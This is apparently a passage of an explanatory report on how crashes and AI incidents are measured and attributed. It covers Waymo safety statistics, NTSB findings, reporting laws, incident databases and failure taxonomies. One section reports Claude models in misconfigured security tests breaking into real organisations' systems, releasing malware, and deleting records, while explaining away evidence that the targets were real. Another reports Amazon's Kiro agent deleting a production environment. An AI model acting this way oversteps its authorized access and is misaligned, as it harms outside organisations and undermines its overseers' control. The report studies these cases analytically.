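| All four | 50.0 | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The confidence interval for the overall reduction runs from 60 to 75 percent. Waymo did a larger share of its driving in Phoenix than the human drivers did, but this hardly affects the overall reduction. If we apply each city's human crash rate to Waymo's mileage there, we get about 192 crashes for human drivers and a reduction of 67 percent.

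Waymo's crash record in Austin led to headlines such as AutoGuide's *Waymo Robotaxis Crash 68% Less Than Humans. Just Not in Texas*. Waymo had two crashes there, compared with 1.9 expected at the human rate. With one fewer crash, its rate would have been almost half the human rate. By June 2026 Waymo had driven 21 million miles in Austin, and it reports 84 percent fewer injury crashes there than its benchmark.

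The result depends on the researchers' judgment about which incidents were reportable. Hughes (2026) expressed doubt about the result in the title *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint Real Hard*. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 incidents before the researchers excluded any. Counting all of them would make Waymo's crash rate 83 percent higher than the human rate, while counting only the 25 that were definitely reportable would make it 88 percent lower.

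Counting all 372 incidents would be unfair, since about half of human crashes never reach the police. The difference would disappear only if the researchers had wrongly excluded about 140 of the 308 incidents they rejected. That seems unlikely, because companies noted some police involvement in only 16 percent of the rejected incidents, compared with 68 percent of those judged definitely reportable.

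No Waymo car had a fatal crash in this period, but that shows very little, because human drivers would have had only about one in 50 million miles. Waymo says it still lacks the mileage to report fatal crashes separately.

### Which human drivers?

San Francisco shows how much the benchmark can matter. Waymo's benchmark there is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues put the human rate at 1.27. The adjustment for unreported crashes explains only part of this gap. Teoh and colleagues also counted the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo operated roughly within San Francisco itself. Dense streets usually have more crashes, so their comparison was probably biased against Waymo. Even so, Waymo's injury-crash rate was 76 percent below their human rate. Waymo reports a 90 percent reduction there against its own benchmark, over a longer period.

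A more common objection is that the average includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. Streetsblog USA (2026) called the human standard way too low. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers in independent safety study* (2026) warned that the comparison might not show how the cars would do against an attentive, sober driver. The crash rate of such drivers can't be calculated directly because nobody knows how many miles they drive. Waymo does cite a comparison with newer human-driven cars, which tend to have better safety equipment. Over about 25 million miles, Waymo had 90 percent fewer insurance claims for injuries than those cars and 92 percent fewer than human-driven cars in general.

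The right benchmark depends on the decision. A city deciding whether to allow robotaxis should compare them with the people who would otherwise drive, including drunk drivers. If it is choosing between robotaxis and stricter enforcement of drunk-driving laws, it should compare how many crashes each would prevent.

A larger share of Waymo's crashes than of human crashes happened in the dark (41 percent, against 27), which TechSpot found surprising. Robotaxis may do more of their driving at night than human drivers do. Without mileage by time of day, the shares don't show whether darkness is a problem for the cars.

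A more serious complication is that robotaxis drive some of their miles empty. The robotaxi was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes that IIHS counted, and a crash with fewer people in it injures fewer people. Waymo answers that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes that set off an airbag fell by as much as crashes that injured someone.

Empty miles also reduce the safety benefit per trip. If a robotaxi drives one empty mile for every mile with a passenger, replacing a mile in a private car takes two robotaxi miles, and a 68 percent reduction per mile becomes 37 percent per trip. (Waymo doesn't publish the share of empty miles, and human drivers also make trips just to fetch someone.) If the passenger would otherwise have taken a bus, the robotaxi may add crashes.

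Robotaxis that crash 80 percent less often than human drivers could drive up to five miles for every human mile they replaced before the number of crashes rose. Where they replace no human driving, even one extra mile adds some risk. Waymo mistakenly says that total driving would have to grow by more than 80 percent before robotaxis caused a net increase in crashes.

### Ninety-four percent again

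In Waymo's figures through March 2026, the reduction in serious-injury crashes happened to be 94 percent. This does not vindicate NHTSA's older 94 percent, which is the share of crashes in which investigators coded the driver as the single critical reason. Waymo's figure is the percentage difference between two crash rates per mile. It covers serious injuries and deaths on city streets in a few places with little snow, while NHTSA's survey covered all kinds of roads across the country and included many crashes with no confirmed injury. Waymo's reductions for two categories of less severe crashes are 82 and 68 percent. Each serious crash moves the 94 percent figure by almost two points, and by June it was 95 percent.

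Many of the crashes that Waymo cars still have involve human error. Teoh and colleagues judged that the Waymo car was not the main contributor to 54 of the 64 crashes. An investigator using NHTSA's old form would probably assign the critical reason for most of those 54 to the driver of the other vehicle. Robotaxis could therefore prevent two-thirds of crashes while the share of the remaining crashes attributed to drivers stayed about the same.

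Waymo's record is evidence against treating "a third" as a ceiling. If automation could prevent at most 33 percent of crashes, Waymo should have had at least 136 in the IIHS study, but it had 64. Almost all the drivers around its cars were still human, whereas the 2020 estimate assumed that every car drove itself. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at Duke University, had said that even a third "gives too much credit" to the technology, according to The Next Web, but that was wrong for Waymo's cars on these streets.

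Mueller and colleagues were not wrong, because their claim was conditional and Waymo did not meet the condition. Waymo programs its cars to obey speed limits and traffic signals, much as they recommended. PAVE's 72 percent lies within the interval for Waymo's reduction, but this match is no better a vindication than the other 94, because PAVE added shares that may overlap and was predicting the effect of automating every car.

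### Crashes that a human driver would not have had

Automation also causes some failures of its own. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. According to IIHS, its software had trouble identifying her, then failed to predict that she would cross in front of it, and then failed to make the maneuver that would have avoided her. In 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company, dragged and probably further injured a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. Most human drivers would presumably have realized that someone was under the car. Cruise stopped driverless operations that October.

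Software faults can also affect a whole fleet at once, whereas one person's mistake is weak evidence of what other drivers will do. TechSpot reported that Waymo was recalling almost 3,900 robotaxis for driving into freeway construction zones. Waymo's comparisons leave out freeways, so this problem does not affect the 82 or 95 percent figures. Even on city streets, a good average over 271 million miles cannot rule out a rare fault that has not yet appeared.

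Crash counts miss other failures. Yarin and Anand (2026), who were both formerly in charge of safety products at the ride-hailing company Lyft, point out in *Why Crash Rate Only Tells Half of the AV Safety Story* that a ride can go badly wrong without the car hitting anything. They also write that Waymo claims over 90 percent fewer "collisions" than humans. Waymo claims that reduction for crashes that cause serious injuries or injure pedestrians, not for collisions in general, so its figures are already being repeated without their qualifications.

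## When an AI system is involved in harm, what gets recorded as the cause?

When an automated car or an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks on its own) causes harm, investigators can often find both a human failure and a machine failure, and either can be recorded as the cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) named the human failure first in all three fatal crashes described below. Amazon attributed an outage involving its AI coding tool to "user error". Anthropic, whose models entered real companies' systems during tests, at first described the incidents as closer to operational failures, but six weeks later it judged that the models had misbehaved as well.

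### The Uber death in Tempe

In March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a lit road at night, away from any crosswalk. According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but its software never recognized her as a pedestrian. Uber had designed the system not to brake in an emergency and relied on the operator in the driver's seat to intervene. The operator was looking down toward her phone. She looked up about a second before impact and began to steer 0.02 seconds before it.

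The board decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed three failures by Uber as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators, and a lack of measures against the complacency that sets in when people watch a machine that usually works. The board traced all three to the company's safety culture. It also listed two contributing factors outside the company: Herzberg, whom it described as impaired, crossed outside a crosswalk, and Arizona's oversight of testing was weak.

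The NTSB described how the software failed to recognize Herzberg, but did not name that failure as a cause or a contributing factor. A count of machine failures based on the NTSB's cause statements would therefore include none from the best-known crash of a self-driving car.

The operator's inattention and the software's failure probably both count as causes under the but-for test. A car going 45 miles per hour covers about 370 feet in 5.6 seconds, and a driver can stop from that speed on a dry road in roughly 200 feet, including reaction time. An operator who was watching the road would probably have had time to stop if she could see Herzberg from about 370 feet away, and so would a car that recognized Herzberg and was free to brake.

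Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organization that had not made safety its top priority, as reported in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe of 2018 Autonomous Car* (2019). Sumwalt wanted people to look at the earlier actions and decisions, whereas NHTSA's crash researchers usually recorded the last event in the chain as the critical reason.

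### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) opens *Moral Crumple Zones* with the Uber crash and uses the title term for the operator's position. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, a human operator absorbs the blame when a system they barely control goes wrong, which protects the technology.

Elish's main historical example is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. Maintenance workers trying to clear a clogged pipe accidentally cut off a flow of cooling water. The reactor shut itself down as designed, but a relief valve then stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators thought there was too much water and turned off the backup pumps. Their control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the steam generators, so they had to infer it from a tank that stayed full.

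Within two weeks of the accident, the Los Angeles Times ran the headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission found systemic problems at the plant but also wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish doesn't deny that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that people singled out their mistakes and paid less attention to the designers of the control room and to the managers, who had known for weeks that the pipe was causing trouble.

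A person can be a but-for cause of an accident and still get more than a fair share of the blame, so the idea of a moral crumple zone doesn't conflict with the NTSB's finding about Tempe. The idea fits that case only partly. The operator had a steering wheel and a brake pedal, and watching the road was her job, but she had not chosen to leave the car without emergency braking. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. The operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation, so she was the only party punished in the criminal courts over a death to which the NTSB had found several contributors.

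### Two BlueCruise crashes

Carmakers now put ordinary drivers in much the same position. Ford's BlueCruise steers and controls the car's speed on some highways while the driver's hands are off the wheel, but the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. (Engineers call this Level 2, or partial automation.) In early 2024, two Ford Mustang Mach-Es with BlueCruise on drove into stationary cars at night at more than 70 miles per hour, and three people died. Neither the drivers nor the cars braked or steered. NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) covers both crashes:

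| | San Antonio | Philadelphia |
|---|---|---|
| Probable cause | The driver did not respond to the stopped car because of distraction, probably by the navigation system, stemming from overreliance on the automation | The driver did not respond because of alcohol, perhaps worsened by cannabis, and distraction, probably by a phone, stemming from overreliance on the automation and misuse of it |
| Contributing factors | The car's automation, including its emergency braking, could not detect and respond to the stopped car; that car was in a traffic lane, perhaps because its driver was drunk | The driver was going about 27 mph over the limit in a work zone; Ford's design allowed this |

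In San Antonio, the NTSB listed the car's failure to detect the obstacle as a contributing factor. In Philadelphia the car also failed to brake for a stationary vehicle, but the NTSB named only Ford's handling of speed. An analyst who searched the two cause statements for "failed to detect an obstacle" would find only one case, although the cars behaved in much the same way. The Philadelphia car's sensors detected the stopped vehicle 0.4 seconds before impact, but the system's confidence in the signal was too low to trigger braking.

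The main text of the report describes the machines in more detail than the cause statements do. Ford's system for checking that drivers were paying attention restarted its timer after even a brief glance at the road, so the San Antonio driver could keep looking back at the screen. It also could not tell a driver watching the road from one looking at a phone held in the same line of sight. Ford let drivers using BlueCruise switch off automatic emergency braking and set their speed up to 20 miles per hour above the limit.

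News outlets differed in which of these findings they emphasized. The NTSB (2026) titled its press release "NTSB Finds Automation Overreliance Contributed to Two Fatal Ford BlueCruise Crashes". KSAT replaced "contributed" with "caused" in *NTSB says 'overreliance' of a semi-autonomous vehicle caused 2024 deadly crash* (2026). WardsAuto reported that BlueCruise itself had contributed to the crashes, while CarPro, a site for car buyers, emphasized the driver's role in *NTSB Cites Driver Inattention in BlueCruise Fatal Crashes* (2026).

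All four versions can be defended from the report. Even KSAT's "caused" fits, because the NTSB included overreliance in the probable cause of the San Antonio crash. Drivers can rely too much on a system only if somebody has built one that seems reliable, so one coder could reasonably classify overreliance as human error and another as poor design.

The Indiana team noted in the 1970s that it would have listed more vehicle causes if cars had come with radar-controlled brakes. The San Antonio Ford had such brakes, and the NTSB counted their failure against the car. The standard will rise further in September 2029, when most new cars sold in the United States must be able to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to 62 miles per hour and at least begin to brake at up to about 90. The NTSB calculated that if the Ford had started braking at the distance needed to stop from 62, it would have hit the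 Honda at about 39 miles per hour instead of 74. By one study's estimate, the lower speed would have cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76 percent to less than 1 percent.

The NTSB's findings also contradicted what both drivers had said. The San Antonio driver told police that the Honda had no lights on, according to KSAT, but the NTSB found that its taillights and hazard lights were probably on. The Philadelphia driver said she was driving no faster than 64 miles per hour, but the car had recorded 72. A police report based only on the drivers' statements would have described both crashes differently.

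### Tests that reached the real internet

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* in September 2026. It describes four incidents in which Claude models entered the systems of real organizations without permission during security tests that an outside partner had built. Anthropic runs such tests to find out how well a model can break into computers, without the safeguards that block attacks in its public products. The models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

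At the end of July, Anthropic described the first three of these incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they had reached was simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based only on what Claude said about them. It now judged that the models were misaligned, meaning they behaved in ways their developer did not want. They had explained away evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their task recklessly. Anthropic found no attempt to hide anything and no goal beyond the assigned exercise.

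The misconfiguration remains a but-for cause, since Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. The models' behavior can also be a but-for cause. Investigators could test this in a way that people who study car crashes can't, by going back to a point in the record, changing the evidence in front of the model and running it again.

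The results differed by model. Claude Opus 4.7 had recognized that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5, which had released malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, mostly carried on when given clearer evidence that it was on the real internet, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. An unreleased research model had broken off its attack once it realized that the target was real, but it did not stop in most reruns, so its stopping the first time may have been luck.

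Anthropic also built a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80 percent of runs, and two newer models did so in roughly 30 percent. Replacing the older model with a newer one would on these figures prevent about 60 percent of the harmful runs, while disconnecting the test from the internet would prevent all of them. The two preventable fractions add up to 160 percent, and neither reduces the other. (Anthropic is cautious about applying the results to the real world, since the models wrote that they were in a simulation before every harmful action, and this time they were right.)

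A separate incident is better evidence that the misconfiguration was not the whole explanation. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 also took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that had deliberately given it internet access. Anyone who had classified the other incidents as "misconfiguration" would need a new category for this one.

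Reporters divided up the causes differently. In *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, The Next Web wrote, "The cause was not a model deciding to break out", and then quoted the sentence about the misconfiguration. TechSpot reported both of the company's explanations, a "failure of operational security" and models that were not "perfectly aligned". The Next Web was right that no model had set out to escape. But the September assessment is mostly about what the models did once they were connected, and a reader who learned only of the misconfiguration would miss that.

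Anthropic investigated its own products, so its verdict deserves some suspicion in either direction. "Misaligned" is a more damaging word for an AI company than "misconfigured", which makes the admission more credible. But Anthropic also cites the difficulty of testing for such behavior as a reason to support a coordinated slowdown in AI development, so the admission supports its policy position. It has agreed to let METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI models, investigate the incidents and interview employees. The company searched the training data for what made Mythos 5 reason in such a biased way but could not identify a single root cause.

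### Amazon's outage

In December 2025, a service run by Amazon's cloud computing unit, Amazon Web Services (AWS), went down. The Financial Times reported that the outage lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, make changes. According to Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, the newspaper's four sources said the tool determined it needed to "delete and recreate the environment".

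Amazon confirmed the outage but blamed it on "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the event affected only Cost Explorer, a tool customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer asked about it. The Financial Times had also reported a second outage involving AI tools. Slashdot's *Amazon Disputes Report an AWS Service Was Taken Down* quotes Amazon calling the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false".

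Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved, but called this a coincidence, saying the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. Gizmodo replied that a person could have made the same error, but that an AI agent made it this time.

Amazon's argument gives good reason to treat the access controls as a but-for cause, since Kiro could not have deleted the environment without permission to do so. But to show that the choice of tool made no difference, Amazon would also need to show that an engineer with the same task and permissions would have deleted everything and started again. Neither Amazon's statement nor the press accounts establish whether an engineer would have done so.

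The phrase "not AI" also presents the two causes as alternatives. Anthropic's incidents had almost the same structure, in that an agent had more access than intended and used it badly. Anthropic could have written "misconfigured access, not AI", and its first report came fairly close. Newspapers preferred to say that the AI tool caused the outage, which has the opposite fault of leaving out the people who gave the tool its permissions.

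The access controls were still a sensible place to look for a remedy. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the tools reportedly had the same permissions as a human operator, and nobody had to review their changes until Amazon made review compulsory afterward. Restricting permissions is familiar and easy, and it also protects against careless engineers. People usually stop searching for causes once they find one with a familiar, easy fix. But Amazon would not learn from this fix how often Kiro chooses to delete things, and its customers might want that information.

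### Blaming users and crediting AI

Amazon sells Kiro and has reportedly urged its employees to use it over competitors' tools, according to Gizmodo. It therefore had a commercial reason to prefer "user error" as the explanation, although the users were its own engineers. The explanation could still be true, but this kind of incentive means that a table of incidents compiled from companies' statements would probably show too many human errors and too few machine failures.

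Companies that cut jobs can instead have an incentive to name AI as the cause. *Goldman crunches the layoff math*, a December 2026 article in Fortune, reports that the bank Goldman Sachs counts 208,000 layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026 that companies themselves attributed to AI. An executive explaining layoffs to investors may prefer to say "we are adopting AI" rather than "we hired too many people" or "sales are falling".

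The 208,000 figure relies on the reasons companies gave for cutting jobs, and it could be too high or too low. Some of those jobs would have gone anyway. Other companies may have replaced staff with AI and called it restructuring, to avoid bad publicity or trouble with the remaining employees. The figure also leaves out people whom companies never hired because software could do the work. And a layoff, like a crash, can have several but-for causes. A firm may cut its support staff because sales fell and a chatbot could take over the calls, when neither alone would have led to the cuts.

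A company that both sells AI tools and lays people off could in principle blame users for the tools' failures and credit AI for its savings, in both cases choosing the explanation that makes AI look more capable. Data drawn from such statements would make AI appear to cause many layoffs and few accidents.

### What companies have to report

Regulators can avoid this problem by requiring reports without asking companies to decide on a cause, as NHTSA does for automated vehicles. Its *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) requires a company to report a crash if the automated system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, and the crash had one of several listed results. For Level 2 systems such as BlueCruise, these are a death, a trip to the hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. For cars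 that drive themselves, the list is longer and includes some crashes that only damaged property.

The order requires no finding that the system did anything wrong. Under the 30-second window, a company also can't leave out a crash on the grounds that the system switched off or the driver grabbed the wheel just before impact. The order covers both BlueCruise crashes. It did not exist when Herzberg died, but it would have covered her death because it applies to prototypes and to cars with a safety operator.

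Because the test is so simple, it also catches crashes in which the automation was blameless, such as when someone drives into the back of a robotaxi at a red light. The reports therefore show only that a system was present, not that it played a part in the crash.

Crash reports also depend on what the manufacturer knows. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash from an online forum nearly two weeks later, and of the Philadelphia crash about a month later, when the NTSB contacted it. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes under the Level 2 rules, but nobody knows how many others it never heard about. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a company whose cars transmit detailed crash data may report more crashes than one that waits for customers to call. NHTSA doesn't require companies to report how far their vehicles drive, so crash rates can't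 be calculated from the reports alone.

The current order also covers less than the previous one. Consumer Reports criticized NHTSA for no longer requiring Level 2 reports when the only listed result is that a car needed towing. (The NTSB's BlueCruise report still includes towing among the Level 2 criteria, but the text of the order limits it to self-driving cars.)

Other rules require somebody to judge causes. The European Union's AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that "directly or indirectly leads to" death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property or the environment. "Indirectly" is broad enough to cover a crash in which the driver trusted the automation too much. But the provider of a high-risk system must report an incident only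 once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one. A provider that sincerely believed "user error, not AI" might conclude it had nothing to report.

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, is much narrower. It requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incidents". The first is death or bodily injury from a loss of control of a model, and the second is death or bodily injury from someone stealing or tampering with its weights, the numbers that make it work. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke it.

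*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (2024), published by the OECD, an organization of mostly rich countries, has the broadest definition. It covers events in which the "development, use or malfunction" of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm to people's health, rights, property, communities or the environment, or to disruption of critical infrastructure. Because the definition includes "use", an event can count even if the system did not malfunction. The definition is for collecting and comparing incidents, and it does not legally require companies to report them.

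The table applies each text to the cases above, as if all of them had happened where and when the rule applied:

| | Required link to the harm | Tempe and BlueCruise | Anthropic's tests | Amazon's outage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA order | System on within 30 seconds of the crash | Counted | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | "Directly or indirectly leads to" | Fit the definition, but other laws govern cars | Unclear | Probably not |
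| California SB 53 | Mostly "causing" or "resulting from" listed harms | Not covered | Probably not | No |
| OECD definition | "Development, use or malfunction" leads to harm, directly or indirectly | Counted | Probably counted | Doubtful |

Anthropic's incidents are the hardest to classify. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents. One of the Claude models downloaded users' data in bulk and deleted records, which might qualify as serious harm to property or a breach of data protection rights. But the Act exempts testing before a model's release, unless it takes place in "real world conditions". Anthropic meant to test its models in isolation but accidentally tested them on the real internet, and the exemption doesn't seem to have been written with that in mind. The incidents probably don't have to be reported under SB 53, because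 nobody was hurt and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. The finding about concealment depends on Anthropic's own interpretation of its model's behavior, which it had already revised once.

The Amazon outage falls outside all of these texts for a different reason. Customers in one region could not look up their cloud spending for up to 13 hours, and that harm is too small to count, whether Kiro or the access controls were to blame. If the same agent had deleted a hospital's records, the phrase "directly or indirectly" would cover it even if Amazon was right about the permissions. A rule for AI agents worded like NHTSA's would go further and require a report of any serious outage or break-in if an agent had been working on the affected system shortly before. Companies could still dispute the cause after reporting the event.

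## What do percentages from AI incident databases and failure taxonomies measure?

A percentage of AI risks, incidents or failures depends on what counts as one item. In the best-known list of AI risks, an item is a heading in a document. In an incident database, it is usually an event that made the news, and in a study of failing AI agents, it can be a label that another AI attached to a log. These percentages can show what people write about or where to look for faults, but not how often AI does harm.

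### Risks that somebody wrote down

Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, collected risks from other people's lists and sorted them by cause. In 2024 they attributed 51 percent of the risks to AI systems and 34 percent to humans. Their version of March 2026 draws on 74 documents, and the shares are now 42 and 38 percent. The other 21 percent arise from interaction between people and AI, or have no clear cause. (The total is 101 because of rounding.)

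Each unit counted is a category or subcategory of risk that a document names. A document that lists "privacy risks" and, under it, the leaking of sensitive information can add two units, and the next document to list them adds two more. Dividing a risk into more subcategories therefore gives it more weight. Plagiarism counts as much as a pandemic because Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe each risk is.

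The researchers found 1,725 risks and had enough information to code the causes of 1,480, so the percentages are shares of the 1,480. They gave each risk exactly one code for who or what causes it. They did not have two people code every risk independently and have not yet tested whether outsiders would choose the same codes.

The collection keeps changing, so the fall from 51 to 42 percent doesn't mean that AI has become safer. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *Repository Update* (2025) describes a single revision that added nine frameworks and about 200 risk categories. If the new frameworks covered criminals and careless companies more than earlier ones did, the human share would rise even if nothing had changed in the world.

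Slattery and colleagues suggest that regulators could address the 37 percent of risks attributed to human decisions (38 percent elsewhere in the paper) through training requirements, and the 42 percent attributed to AI systems through technical standards. But the remedy need not match the cause, as the Indiana crash researchers warned. When a person uses an AI model to plan an attack, for example, the cause is human, but making the model refuse to help is probably a better remedy than a training course.

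The repository is more useful for finding what authors overlook. Only 7 percent of the frameworks cover risks from several AI systems interacting, and 3 percent cover the welfare of AI systems. These are percentages of documents, so they measure how much attention each topic gets, which such a collection can measure well.

### Incidents that somebody reported

The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near harms from AI systems, and anyone can submit a report. According to Atherton's *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), it added 148 incidents from May to July 2026, which brought the numbering to 1618. Judging by Atherton's 2025 and February 2026 roundups, it added between 101 and 109 in each of the three previous quarters.

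Part of the increase came from the research of one person, Atherton. He noticed reports of AI-generated videos around an election in Kosovo, so he searched the local press and worked backward in time. At least 15 of the 148 new incidents, about a tenth, concern Kosovo, a country of fewer than two million people, so the batch is not a representative sample of AI incidents worldwide. Political manipulation makes up 17 percent of the batch, but 8 percent without the Kosovo cases. Atherton warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

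The incidents also differ enormously in size. Discord's automated moderation reportedly banned more than 8,000 users over harmless images, and the database counts this as one incident. It counts two incidents for scammers who reportedly used AI-generated pictures of missing dogs to get money from two Florida families. Incidents can also enter the database years after they happen. The same batch includes an earthquake warning system that reportedly failed in Turkey in 2023.

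News coverage favors harms that victims can see. Someone who loses money to a faked voice usually finds out, while a job applicant rejected by a faulty scoring program may never know.

Yearly incident totals have the same weaknesses. According to FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026*, Stanford University's annual AI report counts 362 incidents in 2025, an increase of 55 percent. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) cautions that the database's counts keep changing, including those for past years. Even a perfect count would not show how much people used AI. If they used it twice as much in 2025 as in 2024, a 55 percent increase in incidents would mean 22 percent fewer incidents per use.

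A rising count means that more reports of harm are reaching the database. One well-documented case is also enough to prove that a kind of harm is possible.

The OECD's monitor is far larger because software does the searching. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* explains that the monitor draws on a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same event. In early October 2026 the OECD listed about 18,100 incidents and hazards, roughly 11 times the highest number in the AI Incident Database that summer. A hazard is something that could have led to harm but did not. In September the OECD list included a warning from China's spy chief about AI threats to national security, which is a very different kind of event from a robotaxi crash.

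Grouping articles removes many duplicates but probably not all. The software could count an arrest in March and the trial that follows in November as two events, or two similar deepfakes in the same week as one. The monitor used the procedure described in the OECD's *Event Registry data* only until November 2024, so a jump or drop around that date might reflect the new procedure.

The OECD points out that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, although they seem to be getting more attention. This share gives the count a denominator, but the amount of AI news is a poor substitute for the amount of AI use. More articles about a chipmaker's profits would lower the share of incidents without making AI any safer. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the monitor's reports into 14 themes and accurately describes the results as patterns of "proportional media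 coverage". A theme's share could fall even as the number of reports about it grows.

### Causes that outsiders have to guess

News stories seldom contain enough detail to show why an AI system failed. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) therefore let annotators guess but required them to indicate how confident they were. For each incident, annotators recorded the system's purpose, its technology and the technical causes of the failure. They marked a label "known" if they were nearly certain of it and "potential" if their confidence was only above average.

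Pittaras and McGregor listed an average of 3.78 technical causes per incident for the first 41 incidents. If they had published the share of incidents with each cause, the shares would have added up to 378 percent.

The annotators marked 48.68 percent of all labels "known", meaning they were nearly certain of them. That figure includes the labels for a system's purpose, which is nearly always obvious. If every purpose label was "known", only about 39 percent of the technology and cause labels were. Readers can use these markings to exclude the guesses, just as readers of the Indiana crash study could count only "certain" causes.

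The method risks repeating its own mistakes. When a report lacks technical detail, annotators consult the causes assigned to earlier incidents with similar systems, so a wrong guess about one translation program makes the same guess more likely for the next. The list also contains only technical causes, so annotators could not record a human cause even when the people who deployed the system were careless. Pittaras and McGregor planned to add other perspectives later.

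### Agreement beyond chance

Two coders can agree most of the time simply because one answer is so common. Cohen's kappa, the usual measure of inter-rater agreement, corrects for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is how often the coders would agree if each assigned categories at random in their usual proportions. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

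Suppose two investigators code the same 100 crashes, and each chooses "driver" for 94 of them. By chance, both would choose "driver" in 0.94 × 0.94 = 88.36 percent of crashes and both would choose something else in 0.06 × 0.06 = 0.36 percent. Chance agreement is therefore about 88.7 percent. If the investigators actually agree on 90 crashes, kappa is (0.90 − 0.8872) / (1 − 0.8872), or only 0.11. Their answers might look like this:

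| | Second investigator: driver | Second investigator: something else |
|---|---|---|
| First investigator: driver | 89 | 5 |
| First investigator: something else | 5 | 1 |

Both investigators would report that drivers caused 94 percent of crashes, which would make that total look reliable even though they agree on only one of the six crashes that each attributed to another cause. An engineer who wanted to study the crashes caused by roads and vehicles would get two almost entirely different lists from them.

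Kappa can be low even when coders are careful, because agreement about rare categories is hard to show without many examples of them. If each coder had chosen "driver" for half the crashes, the same 90 percent agreement would have given a kappa of 0.80.

Experts on AI incidents often disagree too. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a test of a project that uses a large language model (LLM) to classify reports from the AI Incident Database. Two people with backgrounds in AI research first coded 10 incidents independently. Their agreement on the severity of the harm was 0.31, which researchers conventionally call "fair", on a version of kappa that gives partial credit for close answers.

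Several models matched the experts' final, agreed answers about severity at least as well as the experts had matched each other. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to classify thousands of incidents cheaply. But the experts had not agreed much with each other, and the comparison covered only 10 incidents. For a category with one answer per incident, changing a single answer moves the raw agreement by 10 percentage points.

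### Why teams of AI agents fail

Studies of AI agents have better data than incident databases, because a complete log shows what each agent did. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined systems in which several agents divide up a task, such as ChatDev, whose agents play roles in a software company. Six experts studied the logs of 150 runs, averaging more than 15,000 lines each, and the team identified 14 kinds of failure. The team then used OpenAI's o1 model to apply this taxonomy to 1,642 runs of seven systems.

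An earlier version of the study used just over 200 runs, and *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) still quotes its figures. The table compares both versions, with shares rounded to whole numbers:

| Category | Most common failures in the newer version | Earlier share | Newer share |
|---|---|---|---|
| System design | Repeating steps (15.7%), not noticing that the task is finished (12.4%) | 42% | 44% |
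| Misalignment between agents | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%) | 37% | 32% |
| Checking the result | Checking it wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%) | 21% | 24% |

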